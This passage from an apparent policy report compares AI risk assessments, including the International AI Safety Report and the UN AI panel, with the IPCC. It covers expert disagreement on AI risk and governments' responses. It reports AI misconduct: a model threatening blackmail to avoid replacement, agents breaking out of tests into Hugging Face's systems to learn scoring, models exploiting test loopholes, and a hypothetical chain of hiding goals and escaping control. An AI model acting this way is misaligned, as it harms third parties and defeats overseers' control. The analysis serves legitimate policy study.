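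The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was a report by independent testers that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The groups had different expectations about how quickly the world changes and how well people respond to danger, and a single test result would not change those much. The study had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how typical such persistent disagreement is.

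*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a larger panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists that the institute now surveys every month. According to Portfolio, the panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. But the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

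One of the panel's questions asked experts to predict what their fellow panelists would say, which is not quite the same as forecasting AI progress. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP* explains that experts had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, but the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after a reader objected.

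### What the two assessments treat as settled

The International AI Safety Report and the UN AI panel's first report are better guides than surveys to what experts agree they have observed, because both cite research instead of polling opinions. The Safety Report says the evidence is robust for some dangers, such as AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security, but that evidence about dangers from future systems comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The table gives examples from both reports.

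| Subject | What the reports treat as established | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and abuse | People use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
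| Biological weapons | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far practical obstacles still stop an attacker |
| Persuasion | In experiments, AI can change beliefs as effectively as human writers | How many separate conversations add up to an effect on society |
| Jobs | Young American workers in exposed occupations have lost ground, while Danish data show almost no effect | Whether automation will reduce employment overall |
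| Loss of control | Models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | How to keep control of highly autonomous systems reliably |

The "established" column mostly contains observations, and the other column mostly concerns causes, scale or the future. On jobs, the UN panel cites a large forecasting exercise in which experts disagreed mainly about how the labour market would absorb AI. They still disagreed nearly as much when told how fast AI would advance.

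The two reports differ in emphasis on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Drawing on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. In July, the UN panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act. These statements can both be true, and neither includes an estimate of how likely loss of control is.

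The UN panel also lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, biological misuse and whether governance measures work. Loss of control is not on the list, though the panel says elsewhere that ensuring AI agents stay controllable is an unsolved problem. A minister could easily take the omission to mean that the panel is confident the danger is real, or that the danger matters less than the areas listed.

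### Why the disagreement may last

Experts dispute both the steps that could lead to an AI catastrophe and the probability of each. To assess a nuclear reactor, engineers break a possible accident into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results, as American regulators first did on a large scale in 1975. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method works when engineers can identify the ways a system might fail.

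Modest disagreements about the steps leading to a catastrophe can produce a large disagreement about the total risk. In an invented example, a catastrophe requires five things: developers build a far more capable system, it acquires a harmful goal, it hides the goal from testers, it escapes control, and nobody manages to stop it. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a total risk of 17%, while someone who gives each step 30% gets 0.2%.

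The calculation may also explain why the 2023 participants expected so little from new evidence. If researchers proved that one of the five steps was certain, the sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.2% to 0.8% and the worried person's from 17% to 24%, so the gap between them would widen in percentage points.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat as it did in 1958, but a test result describes a model that its developer may replace within months. A sceptic can say that the developer has fixed the fault, and a worried researcher can say that the next model will hide it better. The AI Impacts survey answers were more than 18 months old when the group published them. Experts' predictions have not been especially accurate either. The UN panel notes that AI won gold medals in mathematics much earlier than many experts had expected.

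Many of the people who know most about the newest systems work for the companies that build them. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN panel, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have reasons to keep important information secret. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that executives speak carefully in public and that he heard the same people express fear in private, but outsiders cannot check this.

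Money complicates the matter further because there are financial motives on every side, so asking who profits won't settle the question. Companies that sell AI benefit when customers and regulators feel safe, but they can also benefit from warnings, which may advertise how powerful a product is or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Safety organisations often depend on donors who already think the danger is serious.

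Governments may not need experts to agree on how large the risk is. Suppose a measure costs 10 and reliably prevents a catastrophe that would cost 2,000. It is worth taking if the risk is above 0.5%, so researchers at the lower and upper quartiles of the AI Impacts survey, who put the risk at 1% and 25%, should both support it, while the sceptics in the 2023 debate, at 0.12%, should not. In practice, people also disagree about whether a proposed measure would work, as the dispute over acting early showed.

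### Was climate science any more settled in 1992?

Climate scientists were also divided when governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC attributed any warming to human activity. The IPCC's first report had estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same range the Charney panel gave in 1979.

Their forecasts of harm differed even more. In 1994 the economist William Nordhaus published a survey of 19 experts on the economic damage that warming would cause. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists. That gap is about as wide as the one between the lower and upper quartiles in the AI Impacts survey. The comparison is rough, because economic loss and the probability of extinction are different quantities, but governments signed a climate treaty, though a weak one,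 despite the wide spread of forecasts.

The parallel is much weaker on causes. By 1992 physicists had known for more than a century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and even the IPCC's lowest estimate of warming was well above zero. Nobody has a comparable theory showing that a more capable AI system must become harder to control. Researchers have proposed ways it could happen and observed some of the relevant behaviour in laboratories, but an informed sceptic can still put the risk close to zero.

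AI misuse resembles climate change more than loss of control does. Experts understand how a system that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and they have already seen criminals use AI. They disagree about the scale of the harm and about whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The 1992 UN climate convention is therefore a fairly good precedent for acting on misuse before experts agree about its size. It is a weaker precedent for loss of control, because experts still disagree about whether the proposed causes would produce the danger at all.

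## How the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel compare with the IPCC

When experts disagree about whether a danger exists, governments need an account of the disagreement that they can trust. The International AI Safety Report and the UN AI panel both try to provide this, and people who say that AI needs its own IPCC usually have one of the two in mind. Neither follows the IPCC's central rule that governments must approve what it publishes.

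### How the International AI Safety Report works

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government commissioned a "state of the science" report on advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Pouget and colleagues note that Britain set the procedures alone and gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control. His team finished an interim version for a summit in Seoul six months later and published the first full edition in January 2025.

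According to Bengio and colleagues, more than 30 people wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which came out in February 2026, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers used the comments "where appropriate", and Bengio had final responsibility for the text. IPCC authors have less freedom because they must answer every comment on their early drafts.

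Governments can object to the Safety Report but cannot block it. Ireland's representative objected to the 2024 interim version, finding its general tone "excessively negative".

A yearly report still goes out of date quickly, so the team published two short "Key Updates" in October and November 2025, between the first and second editions. It also narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable general-purpose systems, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues say this leaves the broader concerns to other assessments, including the UN panel's. The 2026 edition still covers labour markets and human autonomy, so its scope is wider than the word "safety" may suggest.

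The Safety Report still has no permanent host institution. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, share the secretariat, and the British government holds the copyright. British and Indian ministers each wrote a foreword to the second edition. The report lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, including China but not the United States, which had taken part at Bletchley. The omission is probably not an oversight, because adding the European Union, the OECD and the UN brings the list to 32, consistent with the report's own description of "over 30". American companies did review the draft, and many of the writers work at American universities.

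### How the UN AI panel works

The UN panel took longer to set up. UN members called for it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. The Secretary-General chose a list of 19 women and 21 men, weighing expertise first, then discipline, region, sex and their countries' level of development. No more than two members may have the same nationality. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can therefore have at most four seats between them.

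The UN General Assembly's consensus on the panel ended in February 2026, when it appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, and its diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The remaining 74 member states abstained or did not vote.

The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose potential conflicts of interest. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can publish a "thematic brief" whenever an issue seems to need one. UN staff provide administrative and other support but do not direct the science, and neither the UN nor its member governments approve the findings. Governments can hear from the panel in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly met for a briefing on the panel on 19 June 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

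Governments fought over the panel's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have a bigger part in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the bargaining well but is not neutral. He adds that governments also distrusted the UN's own agencies, which compete for shrinking donations, and did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies.

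Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN panel, so they passed a vague resolution that did not say how the panel would decide its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI. The panel can study a criminal's use of AI to break into a hospital's computers, but not an army's use of the same software. This exclusion probably made consensus easier to reach, and the panel might have found little evidence on military systems anyway, because states keep them secret. But it also means the panel cannot give governments a complete picture of AI's dangers.

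The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after the panel first met. The report covers seven fields, from the technology itself to culture and child safety. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel can also write briefs between annual reports, and on 21 September 2026 it released *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about AI agents that had broken out of OpenAI's tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief reviews options for decision-makers but makes no recommendations.

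### The three designs side by side

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 195 member governments | No permanent owner; British and Canadian institutes run the secretariat | The UN General Assembly, which created it and appoints its members |
| Approval | Governments approve summaries line by line and accept the chapters | The chair has final responsibility; government nominees advise | The panel alone; no UN or government approval |
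| Sources | Mainly peer-reviewed research | Published research, including work without peer review | Existing research; the first brief also drew on company disclosures and an outside investigation |
| Cycle | Five to eight years, with special reports in between | About a year, with short updates | A year, with briefs in between |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
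| Access to company data | Rarely needs it | No right to it; companies comment on drafts | No right to it; members may consult outside experts |
| Link to negotiations | UN climate talks, including the global stocktake | International AI summits, which make no binding rules | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which cannot regulate |

The last row shows the largest practical difference, which is that the IPCC's reports go to governments already bargaining under a treaty, while the AI assessments go to meetings where governments exchange views. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres called for an international framework to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight, at a summit in Barbados in November 2026. Until governments agree on such a framework, no international negotiator has to consult either assessment.

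### How well each would pass the three tests

The two AI bodies do better than the IPCC on timing, which is one part of salience. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident within three months of the events it describes. The IPCC took almost three years to produce its special report on 1.5°C after governments asked for it. But even a yearly report can be slow for AI. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling about every four months, they will grow about eightfold between editions.

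An assessment also has to answer a question that somebody is asking. Governments agree on the outline of each IPCC report, which gives them a say in what it covers. The Safety Report's team chose its own narrower focus after consultation, and the UN panel picks the subjects of its briefs. Experts may choose well, especially when officials don't yet know what to ask. But Kyoto's negotiators and the Dutch judges used the IPCC because they needed a particular number, and neither AI body has a user with such a specific need.

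The narrower focus makes the Safety Report more useful to governments worried about dangerous capabilities and less useful to those that mainly fear missing out on the technology. Pouget and colleagues expected much of the world, from low-income countries to China and France, to be more worried about missing out. The UN panel offers these governments more because it covers benefits as well as risks, but its 40 members are spread across seven fields.

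Credibility is harder to judge because the two assessments are so new. The Safety Report has the advantage of technical depth, since it draws on more than 100 experts and a staff inside a government institute that tests AI models. It is also free to discuss uncertain futures. The 2026 edition includes OECD scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which delegates would probably have fought over if they had needed to approve the text line by line.

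The UN panel's credibility depends partly on its independence from the companies it assesses. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. Since the panel has no more than two Americans, at least two of the four must hold another nationality, so a rule that balances nationalities does not prevent several members from working for American firms. Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel also has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outlet's investigation, and a shared donor does not show that anybody changed a finding. But the panel's published safeguards rely on members disclosing their interests, and the FAQ does not explain what happens after a disclosure. Barring members from writing about their own employer or funder would address more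 of the criticism.

Oweke says the panel's briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel issued the first brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates beside the original, so readers can see what changes. But journalists and ministers may quote the first version and never read the updates.

Of the two AI bodies, the UN panel has the better claim to legitimacy. Every UN member could take part in creating it, anyone could apply to join, and all governments receive its reports at the same time. The Safety Report's list of nominating countries includes only three from Africa. Pouget and colleagues described the states involved in the first edition as largely high-income, and governments outside that group had no say in the procedures. Both AI bodies still have less legitimacy than the IPCC, because governments have not endorsed their findings.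 A finance minister who dislikes a sentence in an IPCC summary has to explain why the government's own delegates accepted it, but can dismiss a sentence from the UN panel as the mistake of 40 professors and engineers.

### What speed costs

Government ownership slows an assessment both through line-by-line approval and through the time governments take to agree to create the body. About 17 months passed between the Global Digital Compact and the appointment of the UN panel's members, who then took four months to write a report. If their successors wanted to add government approval, they would first have to negotiate a procedure for it and would face the same disagreements that led to the vague resolution.

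The IPCC's review process would also overwhelm a panel of this size. For its Sixth Assessment Report, more than 700 authors dealt with 206,478 comments over several years. If 40 people split that many comments and spent ten minutes on each, every member would need about 860 hours, or more than 21 full working weeks, before writing anything new. The UN panel could perhaps answer a tenth as many comments in a year.

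Even the IPCC is struggling to keep up with its field. The share of climate papers that its reports cite has fallen from about 60% to about 15%. Fourfold growth in the literature would cause that fall even if each report cited the same number of papers. Many papers repeat known results, and a good review leaves most of them out, so a low share isn't a failure in itself. But as the share falls, readers depend more on the selection of papers, and critics can more easily find an omitted paper and call the selection biased. Reviewers of AI research have the same difficulty on a yearly deadline. They also have to sort through work that hasn't been peer-reviewed, because AI researchers often publish important results without waiting for a journal.

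The American record suggests that government ownership gives an assessment only limited protection, because it does not stop a government that has decided to leave. The United States helped to found the IPCC and approved its summaries for three decades, but ordered its own withdrawal in January 2026, a month before it voted against the UN panel. Ownership probably has more influence on governments that are reluctant but still participating, as are most of the countries in the dispute over the next IPCC report.

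Pouget and colleagues describe two UN models that fall between the IPCC and a fully independent panel. Governments approve the biodiversity platform's summaries in less detail than they do the IPCC's, and the platform accepts a wider range of sources, including indigenous and local knowledge. Its assessments take about three years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments can supply data to the radiation committee, commission reports and comment on drafts, but not approve them. The General Assembly then passes resolutions that acknowledge the committee's work.

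The UN AI panel gives governments even less of a role than the radiation committee does. The panel could invite governments to comment on a draft, with a short deadline and no veto, and the UN General Assembly could vote to take note of each report. Neither step would let governments control the wording, and together they might add only a month or two. But governments would still find it easier to ignore such a report than one they had approved.

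### The Carnegie proposal for two reports

In 2024 Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concluded that no single institution could be fast, rigorous and owned by governments at once. They proposed two reports instead. The UN would assess AI's risks and benefits broadly every few years, with governments closely involved in drafting, as they are in the IPCC. Independent academics would write a separate report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse its list of questions.

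Under this plan, the independent report supplies the current technical detail that the UN report lacks, and the UN report turns as much of it as possible into findings that governments accept. Pouget and colleagues wanted the two organisations to sign an agreement under which the UN would formally request the yearly report. The organisations could also share some experts and hold joint events. But Pouget and colleagues warned against tying the two too closely, because a quarrel among governments could then delay the scientists, or pressure to present a common view could change what the scientists wrote.

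They also compared possible hosts for the independent report. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had the best record of producing yearly technical reports but would struggle to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was more independent and inclusive but had less reliable funding. The national AI safety institutes had the technical staff, but most countries don't have one. Two years later, the report remained with the British institute and Mila.

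Pouget and colleagues proposed a yearly assessment by independent scientists, accompanied by a slower report approved by governments. The Safety Report has continued as the yearly assessment, much as they wanted, but nobody is producing the slower report. The UN also chose a yearly assessment by independent scientists, which they had advised against. They feared that such a panel could lack the technical depth of a dedicated report and still fail to gain the political support that a UN body can offer.

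The UN's choice has worked better than Pouget and colleagues feared in at least one respect. The panel wrote a brief about a major incident while governments were still discussing it, which a panel of state delegates could hardly have done. Guterres endorsed the brief the same day, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Pouget and colleagues had also admitted that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, because later attempts had gained less influence and intergovernmental bodies had become more gridlocked. The three-year dispute over the date of the next IPCC report supports their caution.

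Still, two fast, independent reports overlap more than the original plan intended. The panel's broader scope includes schools, farming and culture, but both reports cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If they differ on one of these shared subjects, a minister has no agreed way to tell whether the experts disagree or one report is newer.

### One scientist at the head of both

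Bengio chairs the Safety Report and, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, co-chairs the UN panel. There are good practical reasons for him to do both, since he has run an international assessment before and can see where the two bodies would duplicate or contradict each other. Pouget and colleagues expected some scientists to work on both reports and thought it would help to align them. Bengio makes the final decisions on the Safety Report, but on the UN panel he is one of 40 members, who elected him and could in principle overrule him.

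The overlap makes agreement between the two reports less informative. When a second, separate team examines the same evidence and reaches the same conclusion, a government can be more confident in that conclusion, but the gain is smaller if one person guided both teams, even if he was scrupulous. A scandal or serious error at one body would also damage trust in the other.

Bengio's public positions complicate his role further. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026), relaying a Reuters story, lists him among about 400 scientists who signed an open letter on 13 October. The letter asked for an international body to set containment standards and for advanced models to be kept disconnected from outside networks at first. Just over three weeks earlier, the UN panel had published its brief on the Hugging Face incident, which made no recommendations. A government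 that opposes regulation can now describe the brief as preparation for the letter. Robert Watson avoided this risk by taking no public position on regulation while he chaired the ozone assessment.

However, the scientists who understand a danger best may feel obliged to speak about it, and an expert without opinions on AI would be hard to find. Bengio's views were well known when the panel's members chose him, and the Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent its chair's views. Giving the two bodies different chairs after the present terms would be a simple improvement, and they could exchange drafts to stay coordinated.

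### Getting evidence from companies

The IPCC can work mostly from public data, while AI companies hold much of the evidence on the newest systems. Pouget and colleagues noted that the first Safety Report had no way to use confidential data. For the second edition, 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed a draft. No major Chinese developer was among them, although China nominated an adviser and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers. Reviewers can correct mistakes, but they choose which ones to mention and need not reveal anything new.

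Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries, such as the national AI safety institutes, collect confidential results from companies and pass them on with sensitive details removed. METR has begun to do this informally. The UN panel's brief relied on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as well as the two companies' disclosures. An intermediary still depends on what a company allows it to publish, as METR found at Anthropic. Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, but they can decline.

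The open letter that Bengio signed goes further and proposes an international registry of serious incidents, which the signatories want to become public eventually. If reporting were compulsory, both assessments would no longer depend on companies volunteering what had gone wrong.

### Bodies with narrower tasks

Some proposals don't try to assess everything at once. Bommasani argues that AI has institutions for producing evidence and synthesising it, but none for forming agreement. He wants the NeurIPS conference to take on that task, starting with small pilots modelled on the IPCC. He expects objections that AI researchers disagree too much and that a research conference should stay out of policy, and he rejects both.

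NeurIPS would have more credibility with AI researchers than any committee a government appoints, and it already gathers them every year and runs a large system of peer review. Its weakness is legitimacy, because governments would have no part in the process and the companies that would face regulation are among the conference's biggest contributors. Most economists and lawyers, whose evidence matters for many AI policies, don't take part in the conference. It would be best suited to technical questions, such as whether a popular safety test measures what its designers claim. An agreed answer would help the International AI Safety Report, which must otherwise judge each test itself.

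Another idea is a shared body for step-by-step risk models like those engineers use for nuclear reactors. Climate modelling centres in many countries have done something similar since the 1990s, running the same experiments on their own models and pooling the results, and IPCC authors rely heavily on the comparison. A body for AI could give several teams the same scenario, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and publish their estimates for every step. If two teams' totals differed a hundredfold, readers could see whether they disagreed about the attacker's skill, the grid's defences or every step. Researchers could then study the step that mattered most.

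Such a body could start with misuse, where the steps are fairly familiar. It would have much more trouble with loss of control because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, nobody can yet specify all the ways an advanced system might fail. Precise numbers for an incomplete list of failures could make the danger look smaller than it is.

The European Union has tied expert advice to official action. Its AI Act creates a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the Union, it can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, test the model and, if necessary, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain company data that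 the panel needs for its work, an option that neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel has.

The EU panel's alert system comes closer than either international body to the legal tests that made science count in American ozone policy and in the Dutch courts. A short alert about one model can be ready in time for a decision, and the law specifies who must receive it. But the Commission may act on an alert without being required to, whereas the US Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate once it found a danger. The panel also serves only the EU. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October 2026 that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report. But the Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies offer in the European market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a developer's own training and tests.

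## What has prompted governments and companies to act on AI

None of the international assessments can order a government to act, so we have to look for their influence in what governments and companies did afterwards. The dates of those actions and the reasons given for them help separate the effect of the assessments from the effects of incidents, lobbying and rivalry. Dates can rule out some explanations, because a report cannot have prompted a law that passed before the report appeared.

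But dates and stated reasons can also mislead. Politicians give the reasons that sound best and rarely mention lobbyists. A report may also prepare officials to act when an incident happens a year later. People then credit only the incident, although the officials might have done nothing without the report.

| Date | Who acted | Step | Stated reason or aim | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | California | SB 53, a law on the most advanced models | An expert report, and uneven disclosure by companies | Law, with fines of up to $1 million |
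| 2 June 2026 | US president | Executive order on early government access to new models | Innovation and security | Voluntary for companies |
| 6–7 July 2026 | UN member states | Global Dialogue in Geneva | To discuss AI governance with every country present | None |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Pauses in some training and testing | Break-ins by their own models, and stronger controls | Self-imposed |
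| 25 September 2026 | United States and China | Channel for AI incidents, and a dialogue | To exchange information about incidents | None known |
| 29 September 2026 | US president and six companies | White House accord | Companies should police themselves | Voluntary |
| 10 November 2026 | Australia | Plan for mandatory rules | Safety and security, after an AI agent entered a government health website | None until parliament passes a law |
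| About 1 December 2026 | UK prime minister | Call for an international compact | Official briefing, talks with AI companies, and a cyberattack | None yet |

### California's expert report and SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have set up a state board to oversee developers of the largest AI models. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that the bill would also have made companies liable for serious harm and that technology companies vehemently opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he asked for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom may have wanted better evidence, a respectable reason to side with the companies, or both.

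Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others, to supply the analysis. They published their final report in June 2025. The next month Wiener amended a new bill, SB 53, to include their findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

Several official documents link the law to the report. The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings in which the legislature credits the working group with "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". The legislature later cites the report and testimony from legislative hearings as evidence that the most advanced models could pose catastrophic risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis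 for legislators, explains that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The California Governor's Office (2025) also mentioned the report when it announced the signing.

The committee's analysts also used the first International AI Safety Report to explain the subject to legislators. They borrowed its three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole) and quoted its account of the evidence dilemma, but did not tie any particular clause to the report.

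SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report them.

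No disaster prompted the law. The committee's analysis relied mostly on experiments. In one test, an Anthropic model threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without special training got dangerous biological information from chatbots within an hour.

Wiener had already written a stricter bill than SB 53, so the experts did not give him the idea of regulating AI. AGORA dates SB 53 to 7 January 2025, five months before the final report, and Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* quotes Wiener saying early that year that he was "closely monitoring" the working group. The report probably mattered more to Newsom, who could sign a law based on advice he had commissioned without seeming to reverse his veto.

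### What the lobbyists changed

The experts' influence does not explain everything in the final text. The committee's analysis lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies also no longer had to publish assessments of models they use only internally, and instead send the state confidential summaries.

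Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical incident, mostly to events that cause actual harm, so near misses can go unreported under a law meant to produce evidence. For example, if an AI agent broke into another company's computers and injured nobody, its developer would probably have to report the break-in only if the damage was enormous or the agent had deceived the developer in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe.

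Rivalry between companies may have helped California's SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that several California developers already had good safety practices, and that the bill would turn these voluntary commitments into law and "establish a level playing field". Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. A company that already pays for safety tests loses little if its rivals have to do the same. American CFC producers had a similar reason to want international rules after the United States banned CFCs in spray cans.

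The law only partly binds companies to their promises. A large developer must follow its own framework, but it may weaken that framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the evidence every year from January 2027 and advise the legislature on whether to change which models and companies the law covers. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels do similar work. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general make some of these changes directly, but legislators kept that power.

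### Assessments with less to show

European governments had already decided to regulate AI when the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared, as the AI Act had become law five months earlier, in August 2024. The Act called for a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply, and experts completed it in July 2025. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code while also leading the Safety Report, so he may have carried knowledge from one to the other, whether or not the code cited the report.

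A year later the EU delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The delay shows that governments can loosen AI rules while scientists are publishing new warnings, but it does not mean the EU had dismissed warnings about the most advanced models, because these duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices.

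In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said he hoped the February summit in India would help governments coordinate informally. He did not expect the second Safety Report to produce a treaty quickly. He said several dangers had been "only theoretical until this year".

When the UN AI panel launched its first report on 1 July 2026, reporters asked what commitments it wanted and whether an international body should check new models before release. The co-chairs kept to the panel's mandate and declined to answer. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Maria Ressa said, "The prescribing happens next week in Geneva."

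Very little prescribing happened there. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The main result was an 18-page summary, which the dialogue's own co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four "areas of emerging convergence" that they observed:

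- AI has great promise for development, along with wide-ranging implications for societies.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills affects which countries benefit.
- Everyone should respect human rights and protect children throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four commits a government to do anything, and even the agreement on human rights seems limited. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compare delegations' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law, but a joint statement by the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. The scholars also found very little on where governments might cooperate to keep AI from endangering peace or security. They think universal access to the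 technology is the subject most likely to lead to commitments.

The organisers could have predicted this from their six-month consultation, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first. This fits Pouget and colleagues' expectation that many governments would worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers.

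The forum has had only a short trial of one two-day meeting. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion on 23 July, in which some participants said the panel's report had helped the UN to talk about safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the Geneva talks abstract. The remarks are anonymous, so readers can't tell who had a stake in the meeting's success. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the co-chairs of the next session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, to work towards common understandings on the main priorities. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any sessions after that one, while the scientific panel has a three-year term.

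Rivalry between the United States and China has produced institutions faster than the UN has. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington on AI and economic growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, only a year after China proposed it. The United States sent only a working-level official to speak in Geneva.

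### The Hugging Face breach and the company pauses

A few days after the Geneva meeting, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would be scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

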